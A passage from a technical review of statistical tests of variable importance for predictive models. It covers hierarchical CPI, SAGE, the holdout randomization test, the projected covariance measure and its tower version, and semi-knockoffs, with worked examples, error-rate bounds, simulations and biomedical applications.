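5. runs a t-test on the $K$ scores to get a p-value $p_G$;
6. raises each p-value to the largest among the group itself and all the groups that contain it (its ancestors);
7. multiplies the result by $p$ and declares the group important if the product is at most 0.05.

The tree has $p$ single inputs and $p-1$ merged groups, so there are $2p-1$ tests, or 247 for 124 inputs. The analyst trains more conditional samplers than for plain CPI, but no more networks. The group at the top of the tree contains every input, so its new values are just another row of data, and a rejection means that the model predicts the outcome better than chance.

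Suppose there are four inputs, and the tree first merges inputs 1 and 2 and inputs 3 and 4.

| Group | p-value | After step 6 | Times 4 | Important at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| {1, 2} | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.012 | Yes |
| {3, 4} | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 | No |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.08 | No |
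| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | No |

The analyst can claim that at least one of inputs 1 and 2 matters, which no test of single inputs would have found here. But the analyst would have declared input 3 important using a Bonferroni correction on the four single inputs, since 4 × 0.009 = 0.036. Hierarchical CPI misses it because the p-value of {3, 4} is too large.

Hierarchical CPI can identify a single input as important only if plain CPI with the same p-values and a Bonferroni correction does too, because step 6 can only raise a p-value. The only findings it can add are groups. The loss on single inputs is probably small in most cases, because a group's true importance is at least as large as that of any of its members.

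The clustering uses the inputs but not the outcome. Organ, Kenney and Gu (2026) point out in *Setwise Hierarchical Variable Selection and the Generalized Linear Step-Up Procedure* that choosing groups this way does not bias a test whose p-values are valid for any fixed set of input values. CPI also relies on the randomness of the inputs, so their argument doesn't strictly cover it, but any bias is probably small.

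The choice of distance can matter more. Ward's method usually uses Euclidean distance, which puts two inputs with a correlation of −0.95 far apart even though they carry nearly the same information. *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference* (Renaux and Bühlmann, 2021) suggests using one minus the squared correlation, which avoids this problem.

### Why multiplying by $p$ is enough

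Controlling the family-wise error rate does not require correcting for all 247 tests, because false claims in the tree are nested. A group is null if all its inputs are null, and a null group is topmost if no larger null group contains it. If only input 1 is active in the example above, the null groups are {2}, {3, 4}, {3} and {4}, and the topmost ones are {2} and {3, 4}.

After step 6, a group's p-value is never smaller than those of its ancestors. A false claim about {3} therefore requires a false claim about {3, 4} as well, and it is enough to bound the chance of an error among the topmost null groups. Two groups in a tree either contain one another or do not overlap, so the topmost null groups are disjoint and there are at most $p$ of them. If $T$ is the set of these groups, then

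$$\Pr(\text{any false claim}) \;\le\; \sum_{G \in T} \Pr\left(p_G \le \alpha/p\right) \;\le\; |T|\,\alpha/p \;\le\; \alpha.$$

Paillard and colleagues prove a slightly narrower result, for the groups on a single cut through the tree. The version with topmost null groups covers all $2p-1$ groups at once and comes from earlier work on linear models by Nicolai Meinshausen (2008) and by Mandozzi and Bühlmann in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (2013).

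The bound is often very loose. A perfectly balanced tree of 128 inputs with 5 active has at most 23 topmost null groups, so the FWER is at most 23 × 0.05/128, or about 0.9%. A very lopsided tree can have $p-1$ topmost null groups, so a fixed correction factor that works for every tree can't be much smaller than $p$.

### Easier thresholds for larger groups

Meinshausen's rule makes better use of the permitted error. As Renaux and Bühlmann describe it, the analyst tests a group of $L$ inputs at level $\alpha L/p$, so the whole set is tested at the full $\alpha$ and single inputs are still tested at $\alpha/p$. The analyst tests a group's subgroups only after rejecting the group's null hypothesis. The same proof works because the topmost null groups are disjoint, so their sizes add up to at most $p$.

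In the four-input example, this rule multiplies the p-values of the pairs by 2 instead of 4. The adjusted p-values of {3, 4} and input 3 both fall to 0.04, so the analyst can declare both {1, 2} and input 3 important. Hierarchical CPI could adopt the rule without making new assumptions or losing any detections.

The gain can be large. In an ideal case, an active input with coefficient 1 lies in the middle of a long autoregressive block with correlation 0.9, the noise has variance 1, and the linear model and sampler are exact. For $p = 124$, the table gives the number of scoring rows at which a normal test with a single redraw has a 50% chance of detecting a group of neighbours around this input.

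| Inputs in the group | Share of the active input's variance that the other groups leave unexplained | Rows at level $\alpha/p$ | Rows at level $\alpha L/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 236 | 236 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 183 | 163 |
| 4 | 0.247 | 113 | 87 |
| 8 | 0.436 | 74 | 49 |
| 16 | 0.712 | 54 | 30 |
| 64 (the whole block) | 1 | 45 | 15 |

Merging two neighbours helps little in such a block because the inputs on either side still carry most of the information. The difference between the rules is even larger for a t-test over ten folds, where the cut-off for the group of 64 falls from 4.94 to about 2.24.

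Mandozzi and Bühlmann use a further improvement that binary trees allow. If the pair {1, 2} contains an active input, at most one member can be null, so after rejecting the pair, the procedure can test each member at twice the usual level.

Renaux and Bühlmann go further and let groups not yet tested use the unused level from some groups that were not rejected. If the test rejected {1, 2} but not {3, 4}, it would then test inputs 1 and 2 at 2.5% each instead of 1.25%. If the search follows a single branch and splits every group in half, it tests every group below the top at 2.5%, including the single input at the end. Renaux and Bühlmann prove that this rule controls the FWER and finds at least as much as Meinshausen's rule.

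All these methods can miss an input with strong evidence because one of its ancestors has a large p-value, as Organ and colleagues also note. Their own method controls the false discovery rate and counts a group of $k$ inputs as $1/k$ of a discovery. Their example of why groups are useful has 300 rows and 50 inputs. Inputs 2 to 6 are active, and input 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with input 1, which is null. Benjamini–Hochberg found only inputs 3 to 6. The group method also found the pair {1, 2}, which lowered the prediction error of the selected model from 1.93 to 1.72.

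### The proof needs valid p-values for each group

The theorem for hierarchical CPI uses a correct argument about trees, but it assumes that $\Pr(p_G \le \alpha/p)$ is at most $\alpha/p$ for every null group, which has not been proved for the test it uses. Paillard and colleagues take this assumption from *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. The result there concerns a $z$ computed over individual scoring rows in large samples, whereas hierarchical CPI uses a t-test on $K$ fold averages. The original result is also incomplete for null inputs because, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues observe, it does not deal with the vanishing variance of those inputs' scores.

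The tree can still make moderate errors in the p-values less harmful. A ten-fold t-test with an exact sampler rejects about 0.12% of null inputs at a nominal level of 0.04%, by the rough calculation in the section on cross-fitting. Plain CPI with 119 independent null inputs would then have an FWER of about 13%. If the same rate held for groups and there were 23 topmost null groups, hierarchical CPI would have an FWER of at most 2.8%.

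But a null input next to an active one gets little of this protection. Every group that contains both is truly informative, so its p-value is small and step 6 changes nothing. A poor sampler is also most likely to cause false claims about these null inputs.

In Mandozzi and Bühlmann's simulations, a tree can fail badly when the p-values are wrong. Their method uses half of the rows to select inputs with lasso regression and the other half to test groups of the selected inputs with a standard F-test. It repeats this for 50 random splits and combines the p-values. The F-test is valid only if the lasso has kept every active input. If the lasso drops an active input and keeps a correlated null one, the null input appears to have the active input's effect.

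One of their designs has 100 rows and 200 inputs. The inputs form ten blocks of 20, with one active input per block and equal correlations within blocks. The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the standard deviation of the linear part is four times that of the noise. A declared group counts as a correct detection if it contains an active input and no smaller declared group.

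| Correlation | Correct detections, single inputs only | Correct detections, tree | FWER, single inputs only | FWER, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 93% | 100% |

The tree makes far more detections than a test of single inputs, but most of the additional ones are groups of more than ten inputs, which mainly show that a block matters. When every block had only two inputs, at a correlation of 0.9, the tree made 7.5 correct detections compared with 4.3 for single inputs. Most of the additional detections were pairs, which are much more useful than large groups to a researcher looking for particular inputs.

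The lasso missed at least one active input in 72% of splits at a correlation of 0.8 and in 99% at 0.9, yet neither method made a false claim. Mandozzi and Bühlmann suggest that misses are often harmless because they differ between splits, so few p-values are consistently small. At a correlation of 0.99, both methods nearly always made a false claim, probably because the same null inputs replaced the active ones in many splits. In 39 of a broader set of 42 scenarios, the observed FWER was at most 5% for all methods.

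### The benchmark of hierarchical CPI

Paillard and colleagues compare hierarchical CPI with plain CPI and SAGE, a score explained below. They use the data described in the first section, with 400 rows and 124 normally distributed inputs in five autoregressive blocks. For the linear outcome, they fit ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. For the nonlinear outcome, they fit a perceptron with 100 hidden units and place the five active inputs in new random positions each time.

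One set of simulations varies the correlation at an SNR of 2, and the other varies the SNR at a correlation of 0.9. The researchers measure the FWER at 5% and the AUC for support recovery, the chance that an active input ranks above a null one. Both forms of CPI use the root mean squared error as the loss and rank inputs by their p-values.

Hierarchical CPI controlled the FWER even at very high correlation and at low SNR. Its AUC was no worse than plain CPI's, and its computation time was of the same order. SAGE took far longer, especially with the perceptron.

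This is direct evidence on the FWER with a neural network, which the earlier CPI benchmarks did not measure. With only 100 repetitions, the estimates are imprecise, and the inputs are normally distributed, which always suits the sampler. The error counts cover only single inputs, so they miss false claims about groups whose members are not individually significant, even though the theorem covers such claims and groups are the main reason to use the method.

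Paillard and colleagues credit the better error control to step 6. The improvement is partly arithmetic, because if plain and hierarchical CPI start from the same p-values and both multiply them by 124, the hierarchical version cannot make more false claims about single inputs. The benchmark does not measure how many correct claims the hierarchical version loses in return or how many informative groups it adds, and both need testing.

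### A high AUC with little power

Paillard and colleagues conclude from the AUC that the tree costs no power. But a high AUC is compatible with very low power.

A calculation for the benchmark's sample size shows that a test can rank inputs accurately but detect few of the active ones. It assumes a linear outcome with five active inputs that have equal coefficients, are independent of one another and lie inside autoregressive blocks with a correlation of 0.9. The SNR is 2, and the model and the sampler are exact. With 400 scoring rows and a single redraw, the expected $z$ of an active input is about 2.8. If the ten folds are independent, ranking by t-test p-values gives an AUC of about 0.97, but only about 10% of active inputs pass the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.94. A pooled normal test would detect about 30% of them.

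The fold-level test thus accounts for much of the lost power, and so probably for some of the good error control at high correlation. Paillard and colleagues do not say how many folds they used in the simulations. With five folds, the cut-off would be 9.1 and power would be close to zero.

To show the benefit of the tree, a benchmark would have to report what share of the active inputs the method detects, individually or within a group, and how large those groups are. Mandozzi and Bühlmann do this with their counts of correct detections.

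### Why SAGE is a poor rival for error control

Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE, short for Shapley Additive Global importance, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to a model's predictive power. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in the model's error when it has only the inputs in $S$ and the others are averaged out. The score of input $j$ is the average gain from adding it, over all orders in which the inputs could arrive:

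$$\phi_j = \frac1p \sum_{S \subseteq -j} \binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $-j$ is the set of all the other inputs. The scores of all inputs add up to the predictive power of the full model. With 124 inputs there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ subsets, so software has to sample orders at random.

A null input can have a large SAGE score even if the model is perfect. In the hospital example, knowing $x_1$ reduces the squared error by 1, with or without $x_2$, and knowing $x_2$ alone reduces it by 0.990. The null reading $x_2$ therefore scores (0.990 + 0)/2, or 0.495, and $x_1$ scores 0.505. This calculation averages over a missing reading using its distribution given the other one. A common shortcut is to draw the missing values from unrelated rows instead, which gives the null reading a score of about 0.40 for the network $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$.

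So when SAGE marks $x_2$ as important, the result may be correct for the quantity SAGE estimates and wrong only as a rejection of $H_j$. In the benchmark, Paillard and colleagues count an input as selected if its 95% interval excludes zero, and they describe no correction for testing 124 inputs. False selections would therefore be very likely even if every interval were perfectly calibrated.

The intervals may also leave out the main source of uncertainty. In another implementation, SAGER, the standard errors reflect the variation between random orders of the inputs, according to the *SAGE* page of its documentation. Intervals based on such standard errors shrink towards zero width as the software samples more orders, even if the data set has only 400 rows. The comparison therefore shows that SAGE is unsuitable for testing $H_j$, but outperforming it is not strong evidence that hierarchical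 CPI is well calibrated. A comparison with a group test that uses Meinshausen's thresholds would have been more informative.

### Brain regions in Alzheimer's disease

Paillard and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of 1,616 people, of whom 760 were healthy controls, 529 had mild cognitive impairment and 327 had Alzheimer's disease. The inputs were the average grey matter densities of 116 brain regions, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. A linear support vector classifier distinguished Alzheimer's disease from mild impairment with an AUC of 0.78 in ten-fold cross-validation.

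In this comparison, the left and right caudate, structures deep in the brain, were significant together but not separately. From this we can conclude that at least one of them carries information about the diagnosis beyond the other 114 regions. Their correlation is 0.84, so if no other region were correlated with them, each would keep 29% of the importance it would have if the two were uncorrelated. They are therefore far from interchangeable, and more patients or a less strict test might have separated them.

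The method also selected the hippocampi, the putamen, the thalamus and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, where other studies had found changes in Alzheimer's disease. SAGE selected all these regions and others. Paillard and colleagues see this overlap as a sign of consistency, but it is weak evidence, since a method that selects many regions is likely to include most of those a stricter method selects. Agreement with the medical literature shows that the method can find plausible regions, but it does not measure the method's error rate.

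### Passing importance down the tree

The second application used recordings of electrical brain activity from 1,234 healthy people with their eyes open and closed. Closing the eyes increases activity at about 10 Hz at the back of the head, which is known as the Berger effect. The 442 inputs were the power at each of 26 electrodes in each of 17 frequency bands, and every pair had a correlation above 0.9. A logistic regression on the logarithms of these inputs predicted whether the eyes were open.

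Hierarchical CPI found none of the 442 inputs significant. Paillard and colleagues attribute this to the high correlation among the inputs, which is surely a large part of the explanation, but the test is also very strict. If the p-values are multiplied by 442, a single input's score must be about 5.9 standard errors above zero to be significant in a t-test over ten folds, compared with 3.7 in a normal test.

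To recover some of these inputs, they add a step called importance conservation. Starting at the top of the tree, it changes the scores of each pair of subgroups so that they add up to their parent group's score. The split depends on whether each subgroup's score, divided by its standard deviation over the folds, exceeds a threshold, which they set to 1.645 here. The printed equation doesn't match the explanation in words in any of the three cases.

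| Subgroups above the threshold | Printed equation | Explanation in words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Each keeps its score and gets half of the remainder | Each gets a share in proportion to its score |
| One | The strong one keeps its score and the weak one gets the remainder | The weak one keeps its score |
| Neither | Each gets a share in proportion to its score | Each gets half |

When only one subgroup is above the threshold, the printed equation can assign most of the importance to the wrong one. If only $x_1$ passed in the hospital example, $x_1$ would keep its score of 0.012 and the null reading $x_2$ would get about 1.99. Swapping the two subgroups in that line makes the equation match the rule stated in words, so the printed version is probably a misprint.

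The rule in words can also produce false claims. With 1,000 patients, the score of $x_1$ is about 2.2 standard errors above zero, or 0.7 standard deviations over ten folds, so it typically fails the threshold under either reading. $x_1$ and $x_2$ then each get half of the pair's score in every fold. Halving all the scores does not change a t-test, so both inputs get exactly the pair's p-value. The procedure would declare $x_2$ important although it adds nothing to $x_1$. More generally, if no subgroup within a significant group passes the threshold, every input in that group becomes significant.

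With importance conservation, 55 of the 442 inputs were significant. Most of the importance was near 10 Hz at the back of the head, as expected from the Berger effect, while SAGE spread importance over more electrodes and frequencies. A model using only the 55 inputs recovered 96% of the full model's performance. This result does not show that the other 387 are null or that the 55 are active. When all correlations exceed 0.9, many other sets of 55 inputs might predict about as well, and Paillard and colleagues do not compare the selection with a random one.

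In a small simulation with 300 rows, 24 inputs and an autoregressive correlation of 0.95, p-values with and without importance conservation both ranked the active inputs accurately. Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved error control for importance conservation. They conjecture that false claims would be limited to inputs close to an active one, with the size of that neighbourhood depending on the threshold. Even if they are right, the procedure would not control the FWER for $H_j$, because a claim about a null neighbour is still false.

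## Resampling an input from a model of the other inputs: holdout randomization, tower PCM and semi-knockoffs

CPI redraws an input once or a few times and relies on a standard error or a rank test for the p-value. An analyst with a conditional sampler can also redraw the input thousands of times and see directly how the score varies when the input is null. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as the conditional randomization test. To test input $j$, the analyst

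1. chooses a score, such as the error of a model trained on all the inputs;
2. draws a new column for input $j$ from its distribution given the other inputs, without using the outcome;
3. retrains the model with the new column and computes the score again;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 $B$ times;
5. counts the number $b$ of redrawn columns that score at least as well as the original and computes the p-value $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

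If input $j$ is null, the original column is one more draw from the same distribution, so the p-value is valid for any model and any number of rows. The test needs no normal approximation, so the vanishing variance that causes problems for LOCO doesn't affect its validity.

But with a Bonferroni correction for 124 inputs, the test requires at least 2,479 redraws per input, which means training at least 307,396 networks. It also requires the true distribution of each input given the others. An experimenter who assigned the inputs at random knows this distribution, but most analysts have to estimate it.

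### Why every test has to assume something

Any test needs such knowledge to control its error rate and still have useful power. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters prove that for continuous inputs, a test of $H_j$ that keeps its type-I error rate at or below $\alpha$ for every null distribution has power of at most $\alpha$ against any alternative. At $\alpha = 0.05$, such a test is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Larger samples do not help, because the same limit on power applies asymptotically to tests whose error rate only approaches $\alpha$ uniformly over all null distributions.

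This is difficult because one input can depend on another through very fine detail. Suppose the accurate assay in the hospital example printed $x_1$ to twenty decimal places, and the last ten encoded the value of another input, $x_3$. Then $x_3$ would be null whatever its relation to the outcome, because $x_1$ determines it. Without those ten decimals, $x_3$ could be active, but the data would look almost identical, so a test that rejects in one case will also reject in the other.

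Shuffling always gives a valid test of ordinary independence, so the problem does not arise there. It also disappears when the other inputs take only a few values, because the analyst can then shuffle within groups of rows that share those values. With continuous inputs, no two rows agree exactly, so a test has to assume that similar rows are comparable. Each method below makes that assumption by relying on an accurate sampler, an accurate regression or both.

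### One network and thousands of redraws

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018) avoid the retraining in *The Holdout Randomization Test* (HRT). The HRT trains one network on part of the data and uses its error on the remaining rows as the score. Each redraw then requires only passing the scoring rows through the trained network. These rows must not have been used to train it.

In the hospital example, the network computes $0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2$. With 1,000 scoring rows, the errors after redrawing the null reading $x_2$ have a standard deviation of about 0.0025, and the original error is equally likely to have any rank among them. Redrawing the accurate reading $x_1$ raises the error by about 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.0038, so the original error is about 3.1 standard deviations below the average redrawn one. CPI with a single redraw gives a $z$ of about 2.2 on the same rows, because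 its score includes the randomness of that redraw. For weak inputs, the HRT needs about half as many scoring rows as CPI with a single redraw.

### How the HRT fares with an estimated sampler

Mi and colleagues included the HRT with a neural network in their PermFIT simulations. The table shows the percentage of null inputs that the HRT rejected at the 5% level, counting only those in the same correlated block as an active input. The last column comes from the calculation below.

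| Rows | Inputs | Correlation 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 200 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The rates are about the same in blocks without an active input. They hardly depend on the correlation, unlike PermFIT's. With 1,000 rows, the HRT also found all five active inputs in every repetition. With 300 rows, it was much worse at finding them than PermFIT when the inputs were independent, and about equally bad at a correlation of 0.8.

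Mi and colleagues suggest that the HRT fails in small samples because it cannot estimate the covariance matrix of the inputs accurately. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the sampler uses the ordinary sample covariance of $m$ training rows, which amounts to a linear regression of input $j$ on the $k$ other inputs. The regression partly fits the noise in its training rows, so its residuals there are too small, while its errors on new rows are larger than those of the true regression. The sampler therefore draws values that are too close to its predictions. Their standard deviation is too small by a factor of about $1 - k/m$, and the redrawn scores of a null input with a small weight in the network are too close together by the same factor. The type-I error rate at the 5% level is then about

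$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645\,(1 - k/m)\right).$$

Assuming the HRT trained on 80% of the rows, this gives the last column of the table, which is very close to the simulated rates.

The same calculation shows that a small excess of false rejections at the 5% level can become proportionally much larger at the stricter level a Bonferroni correction requires. With 1,000 rows and a correction for 100 inputs, the test would reject each null input about 0.2% of the time, four times the intended rate. If 95 of the inputs were null and independent, the FWER would be about 17%. It would be above 90% with 300 rows and about 6% with 5,000. An analyst with few rows per input should therefore use a penalised or simpler model of the inputs, or at least estimate the spread of the redraws from rows not used to fit the sampler.

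### The projected covariance measure

The generalised covariance measure (GCM), the test based on products of residuals, needs no redraws but misses symmetric effects such as $X_j^2$. Lundborg, Kim and colleagues close this gap in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022). Their test, the PCM, first learns the form of the input's effect from separate data. In the simplified version that Chakraborty and colleagues analyse, the analyst

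1. splits the rows into a training set and a test set;
2. trains a model $\hat m$ on the training set to predict the outcome from all inputs;
3. regresses the predictions $\hat m(X)$ on the other inputs, still on the training set, and subtracts the fitted values, which leaves a function $\hat f_j$ that describes what input $j$ adds to the prediction;
4. regresses both the outcome and $\hat f_j$ on the other inputs, this time on the test set;
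5. multiplies the two residuals in each test row, divides the mean product by its standard error and reads a one-sided p-value from the normal distribution.

If the outcome is $X_j^2$ plus noise, $\hat f_j$ is roughly $X_j^2$ minus its average given the other inputs. It is positively correlated with the outcome even when $X_j$ is not.

Like tests based on squared error, the PCM can detect only an effect on the average outcome. Lundborg and colleagues prove that it controls the type-I error rate wherever the regressions predict well enough, which is the kind of restriction the impossibility result makes necessary. They also prove that the PCM's power improves at the best possible rate in both linear and nonparametric models, given suitable regressions.

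The variance of a null input's score may shrink here too, but this is less harmful than in LOCO. The expected product of the two residuals is a product of two regression errors, so it can be small compared with the standard error even when $\hat f_j$ is close to zero. The drawback is the computation needed to fit $3p+1$ models, or 373 for 124 inputs.

### The tower version

Chakraborty and colleagues remove most of these regressions in their tower PCM (tPCM). They use the tower property of averages: if a model gives the average outcome for every combination of inputs, then averaging its predictions over plausible values of input $j$ gives the average outcome given the other inputs. A conditional sampler can therefore replace the regressions. The analyst

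1. trains a network $\hat m$ and fits a model of the joint distribution of the inputs, both on the training set;
2. redraws input $j$ about 25 times for each test row and averages the network's predictions, which gives $\hat m_j(X_{i,-j})$;
3. computes for each test row
$$R_{ij} = \left(Y_i - \hat m_j(X_{i,-j})\right)\left(\hat m(X_i) - \hat m_j(X_{i,-j})\right);$$
4. divides the mean of the $R_{ij}$ by its standard error and reads a one-sided p-value from the normal distribution.

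Only two models need fitting, however many inputs there are. 25 redraws are enough because they are used to estimate an average, whereas the HRT needs thousands to estimate a probability far into the tail.

In the hospital example, averaging the network's predictions over the null reading $x_2$ gives $x_1$. The first factor of $R_{ij}$ is then the noise in the disease score, and the second is 0.4 times the cheap machine's error. The two are independent, so their product has mean zero.

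The HRT looks like a very different test, but it is almost the same one. Write $a$ for $Y - \hat m_j$ and $d$ for $\hat m - \hat m_j$. The squared error on the original row, minus the squared error of the averaged prediction, is

$$(a - d)^2 - a^2 = -2ad + d^2.$$

The product $ad$ is exactly $R_{ij}$. For a null input, $d$ shrinks as the network learns to ignore the input, so $d^2$ becomes negligible next to $ad$. Chakraborty and colleagues use this to prove that the HRT, the tPCM and the simplified PCM make the same decision with probability approaching one, if the network and the model of the inputs are accurate enough. The HRT is therefore also doubly robust in large samples, meaning here that it keeps its error rate when both models are estimated from the data, provided their errors are small in combination.

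The tests may differ when there are few rows. The tPCM computes its standard error from the test rows and uses only the average of the redraws, so a sampler whose draws vary too little should harm the tPCM much less than the HRT. Mi and colleagues' small samples would be a good test of this.

### Simulations of the FWER

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the FWER directly, using a Bonferroni correction at 5%. Their simulations have 800 to 1,600 rows, up to 70 inputs, up to 20 active inputs and correlations of up to 0.8 between neighbouring inputs. The default is 50 inputs, 12 of them active, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. They varied one setting at a time and ran each configuration 400 times, so the estimated FWER has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points when the true FWER is 5%.

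The comparison covers four tests:

- the tPCM with 25 redraws per input and 40% of the rows for training;
- the HRT with 5,000 redraws per input and the same split;
- a version of the PCM close to the original, with 30% of the rows for training;
- a GCM that knows the true distributions and therefore uses all the rows for testing.

All four tests controlled the FWER. The first three had about the same power. The GCM had much less, despite its advantages, because it detects effects of this kind poorly. Power rose with the number of rows and the strength of the effects, and fell with the number of inputs and the correlation between them.

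The tPCM was by far the fastest of the three powerful tests. In a separate timing run with 2,500 rows and 200 inputs, it was more than 130 times faster than either the HRT or the PCM. In that run, the HRT used 20,000 redraws per input, or four million in total, compared with 5,000 for the tPCM.

This is better evidence on the FWER than most tests in this field have, but the conditions were favourable. The inputs formed an autoregressive chain, and the sampler used prior knowledge that only an input's two neighbours help to predict it. With the same knowledge, $k$ in the calculation for the HRT would be 2 instead of 49, and the excess false positives would nearly disappear. The learner was a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per input, so the results do not show how the tests behave with a neural network. The HRT ran only at the default setting, so its error control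 at a correlation of 0.8 is unknown.

The split between training and testing also affects the tPCM's power and FWER. Chakraborty and colleagues chose 40% because it generally gave the most power. With 50% or 60%, the FWER was slightly too high in some settings, and an analyst with real data cannot check for this.

They then applied the tests to data from 1,396 breast cancer patients, with cancer stage as the outcome and 164 genes as inputs, at an FWER of 10%. Here they had to estimate the GCM's models, and they used cross-fitting.

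| Test | Minutes | Genes found |
|---|---|---|
| tPCM | 8 | GPS2, MAP3K13, PPP2CB, RUNX1 |
| GCM, tower version | 48 | FBXW7, MAP3K13, RUNX1 |
| HRT | 386 | GPS2, MAP3K13, RUNX1 |
| PCM | 2,265 | None |

The HRT used 5,000 redraws, so it could reject a null hypothesis only if at most two of them scored as well as the original. Chakraborty and colleagues note that it might have found the fourth gene with more redraws. The PCM's failure to find any genes is harder to explain, because the theory predicts that the methods make the same decisions. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the extra steps in the full PCM may be responsible, or that the data do not meet the theory's conditions. The second possibility would also cast doubt on the four genes that the tPCM found.

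All three powerful tests give up part of the data. With 400 rows and a 40% training share, a perceptron would have only 160 rows to learn from. Chakraborty and colleagues do not see cross-fitting as a solution, because it makes the statistics from different folds dependent. A subsampling method could account for this dependence, but it requires a lot of computation.

### Semi-knockoffs: two redraws and no held-out rows

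Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, use every row for both training and testing. The usual comparison fails on training rows because the network has already seen the original values. They therefore compare two artificial versions of the input and leave the original out. To test input $j$, the analyst

1. trains a network on all the rows;
2. fits a regression $\hat\nu_j$ that predicts input $j$ from the other inputs, and a regression $\hat\rho_j$ that predicts it from the other inputs and the outcome;
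3. shuffles the residuals of each regression separately and adds them back to its predictions, which gives two new versions of the column;
4. computes the network's loss in every row with each version;
5. applies a one-sided paired Wilcoxon test to the two sets of losses.

If input $j$ is null, the outcome does not help to predict it, so the two regressions have the same target and neither version should do better. If input $j$ is active, the version that uses the outcome fits the outcome with lower loss.

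If the data are normally distributed and the regressions are exact, a value redrawn using the outcome has the same joint distribution with the other inputs and the outcome as the original value. For a given network, the test then has the same power per row as CPI with a single redraw and a Wilcoxon test. The advantage of semi-knockoffs is that they set aside no rows, which helps most when the network needs more data. They also need only two regressions per input, and the Wilcoxon test can produce very small p-values without thousands of redraws.

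### What is proved and what is conjectured

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid for any network and any number of rows when the true conditional expectations $\nu_j$ and $\rho_j$ are known. Unlike CPI, this result does not rely on an additive innovation. If the residuals of one row do not suit another, the redrawn values may be implausible, but for a null input both versions are implausible in the same way.

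In practice the analyst has to estimate both regressions, and the theory is weaker. One theorem shows that, in linear regression with a ridge penalty, adding an uninformative predictor (here the outcome) changes the fitted coefficients by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the network is sufficiently smooth, the distributions of the two losses then differ by an amount of the same order. Another theorem extends double robustness by showing that replacing an exact regression with an estimated one changes the loss by the product of the network's sensitivity to the null input and the regression's error, both of which are small.

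From this, Reyero Lobo and colleagues conjecture that, with probability approaching one, the estimated difference in loss in any given row has the same sign as the ideal one. They take this as a reason to expect valid tests. But the test can be invalid even if the conjecture is true, because a test over $n$ rows can detect a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Ordinary least squares gives an example. Suppose all three models are unpenalised linear regressions fitted on the same rows. Let $\hat w$ be the weight of the null input in the model of the outcome, and $\hat c$ the weight of the outcome in $\hat\rho_j$. Both measure the same accidental correlation in the sample, so they always have the same sign. The version of the input that uses the outcome therefore fits slightly better, even though the input is null. With many more rows than inputs, the Wilcoxon statistic behaves like

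$$Z_1 + 0.61\,|Z_2|,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The test then rejects about 14% of null inputs at the 5% level, however large the sample. At the Bonferroni level for 124 inputs it rejects about 0.4%, ten times too many. Averaging the losses over five shuffles makes this worse, since it reduces the random part but not the bias. The rate at the 5% level rises to about 32%.

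A lasso penalty can prevent this because it often sets $\hat c$ to exactly zero for a null input, and the two versions then have the same distribution. A ridge penalty only shrinks $\hat c$. The choice of regression in step 2 therefore seems to matter a great deal for the error rate, and a regression that drops weak predictors entirely is probably the better choice for semi-knockoffs.

### Simulations of semi-knockoffs

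Reyero Lobo and colleagues found no such excess in their own simulations, possibly because they penalised the regressions. They used 300 rows and 50 inputs and ran each setting 50 times. In the first setting, neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome was a linear function of the first quarter of the inputs.

Semi-knockoffs controlled the type-I error rate and had high power with all learners. The HRT had noticeably less power with boosted trees and random forests, because holding out rows from training made these models worse. The boosted trees' $R^2$, the share of variance they explained, fell from 0.91 to 0.886. The neural network's $R^2$ fell only from 0.965 to 0.963, and with it the HRT found all the active inputs. For a perceptron, the benefit of using every row depends on how hard the outcome is to learn.

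In the other main setting, the outcome is a single active input $X_l$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One null input is a copy of $X_l$ with independent noise of the same size added, so its correlation with $X_l$ is about 0.89. Semi-knockoffs with five shuffles had the highest power, and the HRT again lost power because it splits the data. CPI and LOCO with an extra term in the threshold found nothing.

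The distilled CRT, a faster version of the conditional randomization test, also did poorly here. It regresses the outcome on all inputs except $j$ and then checks whether input $j$ explains the residual. When $X_l$ is the input being tested, its noisy copy accounts for most of the effect of $X_l$ in that regression, leaving little for the test to detect.

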